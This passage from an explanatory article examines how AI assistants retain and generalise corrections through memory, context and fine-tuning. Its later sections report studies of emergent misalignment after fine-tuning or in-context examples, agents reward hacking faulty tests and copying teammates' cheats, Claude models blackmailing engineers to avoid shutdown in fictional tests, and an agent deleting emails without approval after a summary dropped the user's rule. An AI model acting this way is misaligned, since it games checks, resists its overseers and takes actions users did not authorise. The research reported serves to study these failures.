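| Claude memory | Yes, if Claude saves the topic | Yes | If the note states the rule, within the limits of projects | No |
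| Claude Code auto memory | Yes, if Claude saves it | Yes, for one project on one computer | If the note loads and states the rule | No |
| CLAUDE.md files and skills | Yes, if someone writes the rule down | Yes | Usually, when the file or skill loads | No |
| Dreaming in Managed Agents | Possibly, but it mainly looks for patterns | Yes, once the agent uses the new store | Often, since it combines cases | No |
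| Gemini saved information | Yes, on request | Yes | If Gemini selects it | No |

The last column is based on the companies' descriptions of these features as saved and retrieved information, since they don't publish the full designs. Researchers have built agents that change their weights after deployment, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) surveys several. It also gives reasons a company might avoid such updates: they cost more, can damage earlier abilities and are hard to reverse. Scale is probably another reason. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI would have to keep a separate adapter for each one or risk applying one company's date format to everyone.

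### Training the next model

A conversation can still influence a model's weights later, if the company uses it for training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on. Turning off this setting does not affect memory, and turning off memory does not affect this setting, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026). By default, OpenAI does not train on content from business accounts. Google says that it trains on some prompts and responses but not on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, according to PhoneArena's *Google's really cool Personal Intelligence feature gives you the info you need*.

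This is gradient descent, but it isn't learning from one interaction. The invoice correction would be one example among an enormous number, and any effect would appear in a later model that everyone uses. Checking for that effect would require training the model twice, with and without the correction. The correction would also be a poor lesson for a shared model, because many other companies write the month first.

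### Whether experience improves the work

A product can save the right note without improving at its task. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests for improvement with sequences of related problems in six domains: software engineering, radio-signal monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. Each sequence has a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working through the problems.

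In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Once it has worked out how prices are stored, it shouldn't have to do so again. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so some of what it has learned is out of date.

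A strong model could score well on all this without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start on every problem. They then calculate the gain:

$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

The gain is the improvement in the average score divided by the largest possible improvement. On the database task, Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without it, out of a possible 1. Its gain was therefore 0.346 divided by 0.795, or 43.6%. This is the same kind of comparison as giving a correction to only one of two identical copies.

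Averaged over the six domains, gains were much lower:

| System | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

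The full-context systems keep the whole history in the model's context for as long as it fits. With the notepad, the model maintains its own notes and reads them at each step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a "playbook" of lessons and updates it after each problem.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than dedicated memory. The notepad's results with these two models support that conclusion, as do ACE's. (ACE ran only with GPT-5.4, so its 8.6% should be compared with 20.1%, not 25.4%.) But Mem0 gained as much as full context with the same model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did better than plain context, at 9.4% against 6.2%, although the margins of error are too wide to conclude much from the difference.

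Using the full context was also easier in this test than it would be in a consumer product. The sequences contained between 12 and 120 problems, while a ChatGPT user may have years of conversations. Those wouldn't all fit in the context, so the software has to select or summarise them, which can lose the lesson.

Memory sometimes made results much worse. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the highest score of any system on sales forecasting, but in poker it scored about 115 with its notes and 317 without them.

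### Two opposite mistakes

Some agents kept wrong beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Keeping notes may make this more likely. Suppose an agent decides on the first question that every price is in dollars and writes that down. It will reread the claim before each later question, with no reminder of how little evidence it had.

Other agents revised their conclusions too readily. One that was forecasting furniture sales over five years scored 0.945 on its latest attempt. It concluded that it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it made the next forecast nearly flat, at about 228 a year. The score fell to 0.936. The agent then concluded that it had predicted too few and forecast a rise from 321 to 580. Both times, it gave a small change in feedback more weight than all its information about long-term demand.

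Giving more weight to new feedback would help agents that learn too little from it, but would make the bed-frame problem worse. How much an agent should learn from one interaction depends on the kind of interaction. If someone who knows a company's files says that their dates put the day first, the agent should need to be told only once. A slightly lower forecast score is weak evidence, so the agent should change very little in response.

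Agents also failed to use knowledge they already had. In a patient survival task, one agent had to make estimates for 36 patient groups. The current study lacked the variables that defined 28 of the groups, but earlier studies had covered them and the agent's notes contained relevant information. The agent dismissed those 28 groups as not applicable and submitted the same three numbers for each.

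These sequences test learning from accumulated experience, so they provide little evidence about learning from a single correction. The best-performing system's sales forecasts improved by the third problem, which suggests that a couple of rounds can be enough for some learning. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that updates its weights.

### One round of feedback

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of one correction. It contains 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, the agent reviews bug fixes for a computer chip, then uses its findings to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt a fix and eventually write a notice for customers.

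The researchers ran 17 combinations of model and agent software, all with frozen weights and able to keep notes between tasks. In one trial, the agent could submit each assignment once. In the other, an agent that failed received feedback naming the general area of the problem and could submit again. With feedback and resubmission, the share of assignments completed rose by a median of 5.33 percentage points. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, went from 42.17% to 47.67%, while Sonnet 5 in the same software improved more, from 27.00% to 40.17%.

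Learning accounts for only part of the improvement, because a second attempt could succeed even without feedback. Passing one assignment also unlocks the next, so one successful retry can add more than one completed assignment. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that measuring how much retained knowledge helps would require a matched run that resets the agent's notes before each task. Asawa and colleagues' gain measure includes a similar reset before every problem.

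The software around the model made a large difference. With the same six models and the same feedback, the agent program Hermes-Agent completed 28.17% of assignments on average, and another, OpenClaw, completed 16.75%. Without the reset, we can't tell whether Hermes-Agent learns more from experience or is just better at the work.

### How close the products come

Claude's memory and ChatGPT's saved memories come closest to one-shot learning for plain facts and preferences, because a user can state something once and the assistant can use it in the next conversation. Claude Code does much the same for working habits within a project. The user with the invoices would do best to state the general rule, ask the assistant to save it, and check the saved note. Otherwise the assistant has to judge whether the correction is worth keeping, and Claude Code doesn't save something from every session.

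A saved rule may also fail to change the answer. Anthropic describes Claude Code's notes as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee that Claude will follow them, especially if they are vague. If two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. For anything that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that the software runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model does. A hook could check every invoice date before the agent saves a file, but it would be reliable because someone had programmed it, not because the assistant had learned the rule.

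## How far a lesson spreads beyond the case that taught it

An assistant that reliably follows a saved correction may still apply it too narrowly or too broadly. After a user tells an agent that it should have asked before deleting a customer's contract, the agent might ask before deleting that contract again but overwrite another customer's without warning. Or it might ask before removing every temporary file, until the user gets tired of the questions and turns off confirmations, which would let the agent delete another contract without asking.

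A proper test therefore needs questions whose answers should change and questions whose answers should stay the same. The tests of ROME used paraphrases for the first kind and facts about similar subjects for the second. Most research on how lessons spread has tested only one kind at a time.

### The same facts in context and in weights

Fine-tuning can leave a model unable to use a fact in a slightly different form. In the best-known example, the reversal curse, a model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" fails to answer "Who is A's son?" Models can easily answer such questions when the statement is in their context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts each way.

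One of the datasets, from earlier work by Berglund and colleagues, describes fictional celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training data always put the name before the description for one group of celebrities, but included both orders for another group. The test gave a description of a celebrity from the first group and scored the right name against three wrong ones.

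With the whole dataset in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, which is worse than the 25% accuracy expected from guessing among four names. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had followed a description in training, and those belonged to other celebrities. It had overgeneralized a tendency to produce certain names without generalizing enough from the facts.

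The other tests used nonsense words, so the model could not rely on what it already knew. One had a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. The test question was whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Learning in context again did better than fine-tuning, but by less. Another test used 69 syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because word associations sometimes happen to agree with logic, but learning in context did much better.

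In a larger dataset about 110 categories of animals and objects, however, fine-tuning alone got some reversals right. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model inferred these answers from related facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on "eagles have wings," which makes "eagles are a type of bird" more likely. Context barely helped with categories about which the model had learned only one fact. Long contexts also caused interference, so for the largest datasets the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context.

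Their remedy was to have a model infer what follows from the facts while they are in its context, then add those inferences to the training data. They prompted the model to rephrase and reverse single sentences, and separately gave it the full dataset and asked it to connect one document with the rest. Fine-tuning on the expanded data did about as well as putting the facts in context on the celebrity reversals, and often did better on the other tests. SEAL's notes, which list the implications of a passage, work similarly.

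An engineer could do the same for the invoices. Instead of training on the sentence "Dates in this company's files put the day first", the engineer could have a model write dozens of worked examples of reading dates, along with some from companies that put the month first. The training would then cover cases where the rule applies and cases where it doesn't, but only those that a person or a model had thought of. These experiments trained models on whole datasets, so they are weaker evidence about a single correction.

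### What a lesson is worth on new questions

Chlon and Huang derive a law that applies to both routes. They measure a lesson's gain on a question by how much it raises the probability of the right answer, in bits:

$$\Gamma = \log_2\frac{p_{\text{after}}(Q)}{p_{\text{before}}(Q)}$$

Here Q is the right answer to the question. If a lesson raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the gain is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the lesson makes the right answer less likely, the gain is negative. Averaged over questions, the gain is

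$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] = I(Q;Z) + \text{KL}(P^*_Q\,\|\,p_0) - \text{dec}$$

Z is whatever holds the lesson, either the stored keys and values of the context or the fine-tuned weights. The first term is the number of bits Z stores about the answer. The second is the value of correcting the model's prior, its general expectations before it learns anything about this case. P* is the true distribution of answers and p₀ is the model's original one. The last term, the decoding loss, is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best ones Z allows.

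Suppose half of an assistant's business customers write the day first and half write the month first, but the model gives day-first a probability of only 10%. A note then tells it which convention each customer uses. With two equally common conventions, the note stores 1 bit. Correcting the model's expectation is worth

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.1}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.9}\approx 0.74 \text{ bits}$$

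If the model gives the right convention a probability of 80% after reading the note, the decoding loss is log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, and the expected gain is 1 + 0.74 − 0.32 = 1.42 bits. Averaging the gains for the two groups directly gives the same result. The gain is 3 bits for day-first customers and −0.17 bits for month-first customers, for whom the probability of the right answer drops from 90% to 80%.

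The law favours context when all the relevant material fits in it. A transformer's context memory then keeps all the information, so fine-tuning can beat context by no more than what the model loses by failing to use that information. The law favours weights when there is much more relevant material than the context can hold, because fine-tuning can draw on all of it, provided the trained part is large enough. An adapter that can store only a few bits may never catch up, no matter how much data it gets.

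Chlon and Huang tested this on a small transformer trained to solve regression problems, for which they could calculate every term. When the context held only the latest 8 examples, fine-tuning did better than learning in context once there were 128 examples to learn from. When the context held the latest 16, fine-tuning did better once there were 256. When all the examples fitted in the context, learning in context was better by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per query, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model worse.

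With GPT-2, by contrast, fine-tuning was still better by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, even on passages that fitted in its context. The model had the text in context but didn't adjust its general expectations enough. The reversal curse may be the same problem in the weights. If the fine-tuned Gemini model had stored which name went with which description, its failure to answer in reverse would count as decoding loss.

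The law can detect overspreading only if the test questions include cases the lesson shouldn't change. If every question is about this company's invoices, a model that now reads all dates day-first looks perfect. Suppose the test also includes an invoice from an American supplier, and the model's probability for the correct reading of its date falls from 90% to 20%. That question then counts as a loss of 2.17 bits.

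### When good examples teach the wrong thing

A lesson can be correct where the model learned it and harmful elsewhere. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on examples of good behaviour in one setting, then tested them in settings where that behaviour would be inappropriate. On gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers (answers that conflict with the values the model should follow) rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. On privacy, it rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The effect on physical safety was smaller for the Llama models, which did badly before fine-tuning.

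As a hypothetical example, a model that has learned to withhold personal details from strangers might also withhold a patient's allergies from their doctor. Someone who checked every training example for harmful content would find nothing wrong. They would see the problem only by testing the model outside the setting of those examples.

### Emergent misalignment from fine-tuning

Lessons from bad examples can spread even further. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

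Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 requests in each. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

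The effect was weaker in more realistic conditions. Training on real human-written data produced broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly malicious, though it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and found the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that controlled the misalignment most strongly. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, was active on text by toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, training on bad advice about cars strengthens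 a character the model had already learned in pretraining.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that fine-tuning on bad examples switches a model to an evil persona. They fine-tuned six open models on such examples and tested them on 822 questions from ordinary chatbot users. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each question was to the average for the training prompts. Closer questions got more harmful answers after training, and the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. When they instead prompted a model to act out an evil persona, distance made no difference.

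The correlation is probably weaker for individual questions, since Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 and reported each model's best-performing layer. But the pattern held across many layers. This counts against a complete change of character, though a persona feature could still contribute if training strengthens it mostly on nearby questions. Distance limits a lesson's influence much as a similarity threshold limits when a stored correction applies, except that the influence fades gradually and nobody chooses where it stops.

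How far a lesson spreads depends on its format as well as its subject matter. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. They also found that the internal changes behind misalignment differed between datasets. Removing the "misalignment direction" found in a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice behave worse.

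### Emergent misalignment from context

Examples in the context can have the same effect without changing the weights, as Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025. They attribute this to a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow its context. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues studied which features of the context matter. They put eight harmful answers about personal finance or extreme sports into the context of Gemini 3.1 Pro, then asked it a wide range of questions.

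They presented the same answers in two ways. In one version, they looked like earlier replies in a pattern for the model to continue. In the other, they were documents for the model to consult. On 35 questions unrelated to the examples, the rates of misaligned answers were:

| Harmful answers about | Shown as replies to continue | Shown as documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports | 31.4% | 1.4% |

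In one case, someone asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off the person's existing social support after reading the answers as replies, but suggested learning the language gradually and building a community after reading them as documents.

Documents could have the same effect if the prompt asked the model to continue in their style. For finance, this request raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68.0% on the full set of questions. The same request with safe documents produced no misaligned answers, so the context had to both contain bad behaviour and prompt the model to continue it.

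The effect varied a lot between models. Grok 4.1 was susceptible too, but it largely ignored harmful text in tool outputs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. For Gemini, the finance effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts, as the model refused more often.

This matters for memory systems that store whole episodes, including the assistant's mistakes. In these tests, at most 4.8% of answers were misaligned when past conversations were included without a request to continue the pattern. But memory software may well include such a request, since the memory is often there so that the assistant will follow past experience. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a system message that marked the old text as untrusted evidence reduced the rate from 40–56% to zero, although they did not test attacks designed to get around it.

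We can't tell from these experiments which route is more dangerous. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples per field and asked 44 questions, while Liu and colleagues showed Gemini eight examples and used different questions and a different judge. To compare the routes fairly, researchers would give one model the same bad examples by both, as Lampinen and colleagues did with facts.

The reversal curse also doesn't show that fine-tuning always spreads a lesson less than context does. Fine-tuning failed to carry a fact from one word order to another, but it carried bad advice about cars into a question about money. This may be because gradient descent favours any change that makes the training answers more likely. A general shift towards bad advice does this for thousands of examples at once, whereas learning to reverse a fact doesn't help with any of them.

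### Cheating among agents

Agents that share their work can pick up bad behaviour from one another while their weights stay fixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that each contained a faulty test no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests. An agent could honestly submit a correct program and fail, report the problem, or cheat by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Cheating in this way is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

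When agents running GPT-5.6-Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Seeing the cheat was only part of the cause. The team instructions also said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With this statement and an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents (44%) cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record but no such statement. A single accepted cheat further raised the rate from 44% to 96%, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

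Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% did. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%, so most of the carry-over depended on the conversation itself. A memory that saved the accepted code might transmit more than these notes did, and Vaid leaves the effect of such memories as an open problem.

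Cheating did not always carry over from one problem to the next. In networks of 256 agents, where the record did not mark any work as accepted, cheating spread from one planted cheater. When honest agents stayed silent, 30% of agents were cheating on the first problem by the last round. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Correcting the record reduced copying but didn't stop it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test. A saved correction that includes the original mistake could also lead agents to repeat it, at least when the mistake offers an easier way to finish the task.

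Warnings worked better before the system had approved the cheat. After an honest agent warned its teammates in the chat, 20% of them cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, but 82% did when it was labeled "accepted".

### How far alignment training reaches

Good behaviour that developers train into the weights often spreads less than they want. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, and its lessons did not carry over well to an agent using tools on its own. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

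They tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took a harmful action in three tests, which offered it opportunities for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Added training data | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with better explanations of the assistant's ethical reasoning | About 3% |
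| A larger set of those scenarios | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice data was much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. It also had about 1/28 as much text as the larger set of scenarios. But the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

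Training on scenarios similar to the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. This is especially dangerous because the developer loses a warning sign while much of the underlying problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained on ethical advice did best in the audits.

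Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing the behaviour alone. Their view fits the remedy for the reversal curse, in which writing out what follows from a fact helped a model use that fact in new ways.

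The eight bad examples that changed about 30% of Gemini's answers are hard to compare with the 10,000 good ones that barely improved Claude's, because the models and tests were different. The bad examples also had no effect on several models. Good behaviour can spread quickly too. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples, even on unrelated subjects, restored a model that had become misaligned. That model had behaved well before, so the examples may only have revived what it had already learned.

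Anthropic's overall experience has been less encouraging than its best experiments. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

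## Whether the change lasts and leaves other behaviour alone

A correction that works on the day a user makes it can later stop working or affect other behaviour. The assistant with the invoices might read dates correctly for a month and then go back to reading the month first. Or it might keep getting the dates right but, after a year of saved notes, mention one client's figures in a letter to another client. People call both problems instability, but they are different. A lesson persists if the system still gives the corrected answer after more time and more lessons. An update is contained if behaviour outside the lesson's scope stays as it was.

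A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. An assistant that ignores every correction is perfectly contained, because nothing about it changes. Both kinds of failure can occur wherever the lesson is stored:

| Where the lesson sits | How the lesson can be lost | How other behaviour can change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The software cuts or summarises the text that contains it | Added text draws attention away from other instructions |
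| External memory | The software deletes the note, rewrites it or fails to retrieve it | The software retrieves notes where they don't belong |
| Weights | Later updates overwrite it | The update alters answers that depend on the same weights |

### Edits that later edits disturb

In the two-weight model, fixing a new answer damaged an old one. Later corrections can damage an earlier correction stored in the weights in the same way. In *ForgetBench*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this by making 500 edits in sequence to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After every 10 edits, they tested the model on all the edits so far. In one set of tests, each edit changed an attribute of a made-up person, such as Donald Rodriguez's age, which went from 79 to 22.

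They define an edit's age as the number of edits that came after it. Let Z[t, i] be 1 if the model answers the question about edit i correctly in test round t, and 0 if it doesn't. With k edits between rounds, the forgetting curve is

$$\mathcal{F}(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[Z[t,i]\;\big|\;tk-i=\Delta\big]$$

F(100), for example, is the share of correct answers about facts edited 100 edits ago. The half-life is the age at which accuracy falls to half its starting value, F(0). Suppose a model is right about 90% of new edits, 50% of those aged 200 and 40% of those aged 210. Its accuracy reaches 45%, half of 90%, midway between the last two ages, so the half-life is 205 edits.

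The results for one model, Llama-3.1 8B, show how much the editing method matters:

| Method | Newest edit correct | Older edits correct | Half-life in edits | Change when reworded | Output made of real words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | none | none | 0.1% |
| WISE | 2% | 3.1% | 82 | −0.1 points | 91.0% |
| UltraEdit | 6% | 2.3% | 15 | −0.3 points | 92.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 98% | 73.3% | 236 | −16.1 points | 89.6% |

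With MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, the model lost the edited facts and stopped producing recognisable words. The half-life is misleading for WISE, which is right only 3% of the time and so has little accuracy to lose.

Edits made with AlphaEdit lasted far better than those made with the other methods, but mainly when the question kept its original wording. DeepSeek-R1 7B, edited this way, answered 97.9% of the questions about older edits correctly, and its accuracy did not decline over the 500 edits. When Gu and colleagues reworded the questions, accuracy was 93 percentage points lower, which suggests the edits did little more than store answers to exact wordings in the weights.

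Across the four models, AlphaEdit lost more from rewording where it had retained more of its edits. This is partly because the loss can't exceed the retention score, which was only 27.5% on Llama-3 8B. Subtracting the loss from the retention score gives a rough estimate of retention for a user who rephrases: 57% on Llama-3.1, 33% on Qwen-2.5, 22% on Llama-3 and 5% on DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest retention before rewording.

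A second test used questions about who followed whom and who posted what in a simulated social network. UltraEdit's accuracy on older edits was 51–76%, up from 2–7% in the first test. AlphaEdit's accuracy on DeepSeek-R1 fell by 33 points when questions were reworded, a smaller drop than before. Gu and colleagues think that connected facts give the model more ways to reach an answer. The multiple-choice format may also have helped. Guessing among four options would score 25%, and WISE scored between 26% and 43%.

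Five hundred edits is a lot for one user but very few for a shared model, since a company with a few thousand users could receive that many corrections in a day. However, these tests used synthetic facts and did not include fine-tuning.

Rehearsing old lessons during fine-tuning protects them, but the protection may weaken as lessons accumulate. *In-Cell Learning* rehearsed each old sentence about twelve times during the second update. By the sixth update, there were five times as many old sentences, and each was rehearsed about twice.

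### Rules that disappear from the context

A lesson in the context can be lost more simply, when the software removes it. When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, some systems cut the oldest text. Others use compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the conversation. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long tasks.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, the step in which the software summarises the conversation. The software then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the user's rule. Repeating the rule after the summary reduced the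 number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. Losing the rule was therefore the main cause, but the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was in the context.

They also inserted 15 different rules into the first message of conversations about 100,000 tokens long. Keeping only the five most recent turns lost nearly all of the rules. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the rules on average, and kept more when the conversation was shorter or the user stated the rules later. Labelling a rule as important raised one summariser's retention from 9.1% to 22.0%.

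Wang and colleagues got much better results by keeping the rules in a separate list, in effect an external memory. A small model read each user message and copied any lasting rule into the list, which the software attached to the summary. This preserved over 90% of the rules. On questions with two options, the downstream model followed the user's rule 93–96% of the time, compared with about 54% when it had only the summary.

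The 17% figure is probably too pessimistic for current products, since most of the summarisers were small or open models and many of the conversations were stitched together from unrelated ones. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The next summary kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. It lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

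The pattern was similar when stronger models rebuilt programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, which forbade copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the models were told to keep constraints when summarizing. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule cannot be recovered. Part of the rise may also come from which models wrote the later summaries, since the GPT models dropped more rules and averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run with the earliest compaction.

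Developers could easily miss this loss. Among the models whose conversations were regularly summarised, task scores for the two with the longest context hardly depended on how often this happened. Salle and colleagues explain that the agents could reread their own files, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. The invoice lesson also exists only in the conversation. The invoices stay on disk, but they don't record the user's remark that the day comes first. However, losing the rules did not cause the agents to start cheating, because the cheating began before the first summary.

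### Interference in a long context

Even if the software deletes nothing, a longer context can weaken a lesson. In the earlier attention example, the word "first" received 79% of the attention when there were two other tokens. With 100 others like them, it would receive about 7%. A trained model can compensate by giving relevant words higher scores, but evidently this is not always enough. Studies cited in *Slipstream* found that accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the context grew, although all the relevant information was still there.

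*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this dilution from deletion, where a summary leaves the rule out. Pinning a rule, so that every summary includes it, prevents deletion but not dilution by the other text.

Lessons in the context can also interfere with one another. Suppose a model with linear attention first sees the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and later sees 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 for a different task. Given the input 3, the model outputs 6 if it has seen only the first pair of examples and 9 if it has seen only the second. With the same step size and all four examples, it outputs 7.5, which is wrong for both tasks. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) proves that, in linear attention, sharing attention across tasks causes forgetting and makes the result depend on the order of tasks, even though the weights don't change. A full transformer can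 often use the surrounding text to identify which examples apply.

### Notes that fade or change

Saving a lesson outside the conversation protects it from compaction, but many memory systems also delete or rewrite their notes. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe one way to decide what to delete. The software gives each note a weight that falls with the time since it last retrieved the note:

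$$w(\Delta\tau)=\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

Here Δτ is the time elapsed, η sets the speed of the decline and κ sets its shape. If η is 30 days, κ is 1 and the software deletes notes whose weight falls below 0.1, a note disappears after 69 days without use. If the company's invoices come once a quarter, the day-first rule will be gone each time the assistant needs it. Without decay, though, the system may keep using a rule after the company has changed its date format.

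Repeatedly rewriting a note can also change its meaning, which Lam and colleagues call semantic drift. An agent might shorten "Dates in this company's files put the day first" to "Dates put the day first", and would then misread the month-first dates on an American supplier's invoices.

Some systems have a fixed amount of space and remove the entries they use least. In Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, an agent learned skills for algebra, then geometry, then number theory, and the new skills pushed out older ones. With GPT-4o mini, the agent scored 82.6% on algebra at the end, compared with 84.4% when the software merged similar skills and protected useful ones. In a memory of past experience, protecting reliable records cut the average loss on earlier tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%. Fine-tuned models in the same study also lost earlier knowledge. The losses from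 stored skills and memories were modest, but they show that lessons can displace one another even when they share no weights.

### Unsafe behaviour after memory accumulates

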